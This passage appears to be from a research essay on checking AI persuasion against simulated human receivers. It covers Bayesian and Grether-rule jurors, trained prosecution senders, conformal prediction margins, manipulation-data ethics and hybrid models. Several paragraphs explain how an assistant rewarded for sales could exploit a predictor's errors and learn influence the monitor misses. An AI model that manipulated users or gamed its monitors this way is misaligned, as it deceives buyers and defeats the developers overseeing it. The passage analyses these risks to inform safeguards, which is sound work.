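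Large models instructed to follow a rule for updating beliefs mostly changed their verdicts in the direction the rule implied. The rules included Bayes' rule, Grether's rule and a form of motivated updating in which the court stays close to its earlier belief. Smaller models often failed to follow the rules. Even models instructed to be Bayesian convicted more often if the incriminating evidence came first, although order makes no difference to a Bayesian who has seen all the evidence.

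Cheng and colleagues therefore trained three small models, rewarding them for stating a probability of guilt close to the equation's. On parameter values outside the training range, the average error fell from about 26 percentage points to about 19, a 26.5% reduction.

This figure measures distance from the equation. Suppose Grether's rule predicts that a juror will be 60% confident of guilt, but the real juror would say 80%. A simulated juror who says 60% gets a perfect score, and one who says 70% scores worse despite being closer to the real juror. Training a model to match the equation can therefore make it worse at predicting people whenever the equation is wrong about them. The training also doesn't carry over well to rules the model wasn't trained on. Models trained only on Grether's rule improved least on motivated updating.

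Cheng and colleagues did use real decisions in their test. They estimated the exponents in Grether's rule from the verdicts in each of 446 court sessions, covering 56,623 cases, and gave these exponents to the language models. The stronger models then matched the real verdicts more often, by roughly 4.7% to 9.1%, than when asked to play a described character. But a verdict shows only which side of a threshold a belief was on, so a simulated court that was 51% confident of guilt and a real one that was 99% confident could both convict.

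### A sender that learns from the predictor's mistakes

Cheng and colleagues also trained senders, the models that play the prosecution. Senders trained on a mixture of simulated receivers changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than senders trained only on Bayesian receivers, even when the receiver was GPT-5-mini, which was not used in training. Their arguments emphasised causal links and anticipated objections. Because the receivers in training and testing were simulated, the result doesn't show how much more these senders would persuade people. It does suggest that a varied model of human receivers built for safety checks could also be used to train a manipulator.

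A sender can exploit a predictor's errors without knowing how the predictor works. Suppose an assistant may send only messages that are predicted to leave buyers' beliefs about a faulty car unchanged. The true effects differ from this prediction by normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points, so a message picked at random has no effect on average. If the assistant learns from its sales which messages work best, the best it finds will raise beliefs by about 12.5 points when there are 100 messages to choose from and about 19 when there are 10,000, even though the predictor's accuracy over all the messages has not changed.

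If developers also penalise the assistant during training for influence that the predictor detects, while rewarding it for sales, they will push it towards influence that the predictor misses. They can retrain the predictor on the new messages, but only after some users have responded to them.

Statisticians can put a guaranteed margin on any predictor, however crude, with a method called *conformal prediction*. Suppose developers record 999 conversations with randomly chosen users and calculate how much each user's shift exceeded the prediction. They rank these errors from lowest to highest and use the 950th as the margin. The next user's shift then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the prediction by more than this margin.

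With GPT-4o's errors in PUPPET, the margin would be about 34 points if the errors followed a normal distribution. To keep shifts below 40 points for 95% of users, a verifier would have to reject any conversation with a predicted shift above 6 points. The 5% failure rate is an average over everyone, so the margin might fail for most members of some small group. The method also assumes that the next conversation comes from the same source as the first 999, so the guarantee no longer applies if the assistant keeps learning after the developers set the margin.

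### Data that researchers should hesitate to collect

To learn what manipulation does to people, a network needs examples of people being manipulated. Shen and colleagues had ethics board approval, obtained consent to the procedure, and excluded topics such as self-harm and illegal activity. They acknowledge that their data may therefore understate how strong manipulation can be when more is at stake. A network trained on such data would be least reliable in high-stakes cases, where its mistakes would do the most damage.

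Rare reactions make the problem worse. If a message badly misleads one user in 1,000, researchers would have to show it to about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing this happen at least once. The experiments with invented test scores in the sixth section showed that explaining the deception afterwards may not fully undo its effects. The records could also help someone train a system to manipulate, though Shen and colleagues have made theirs public so that others can develop protections.

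Researchers could avoid some of these harms by testing false claims about imaginary products or persuading people of things that are true. They would then have to show that people react the same way when the stakes are real.

### Can a theory constrain the network?

A hybrid model could combine a neural network's accuracy with limits that people can inspect. The cognitive model prior of Bourgin and colleagues is a hybrid only at the start of training. Training on human data may then override any part of the cognitive theory, so a verifier could not assume that the final network still fits it.

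Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve a simple model. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts had rated them positively. A rule generated by a language model held that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. When the researchers looked at choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this rule did not, they found that people sometimes followed the best expert against the majority. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. The new model was still interpretable and fitted the data as well as Centaur, with a score of 71.7 against 72.5 on a scale where lower is better.

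A verifier could check such a model on every possible input, since four yes-or-no ratings for each of two products allow only 256 combinations. Nobody can list every possible conversation, and a simple model that works for product ratings may have no counterpart for free text.

A stricter hybrid would build the limit into the network. The network would read a message and produce a likelihood ratio, which its structure would keep between 1/3 and 3, and Bayes' rule would use that ratio to update the simulated car buyer's belief. No single message could then take the buyer from 25% past 50%, whatever the network had learned, and a verifier could prove this without analysing the network. But the limit is an assumption about people, and training can't make it true. If a message multiplies a real buyer's odds by 10, the proof doesn't hold for her, and more data won't help because the network can't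 produce a ratio above 3.

Any of these models could support a proof about people only if someone bounded the factor by which a real user's odds can exceed the predicted odds. The bound would have to hold for every user in scope and every message the system could send, including messages it learns to write later. If the error can recur with each message, it would also have to be very small, because it would compound. Developers need a predictor when there are too many possible messages to test on people, but then they can't test the predictor's errors on all of those messages either. If an assistant could send only 200 fixed sentences, developers could measure the effect of each one on people and would hardly need a predictor.
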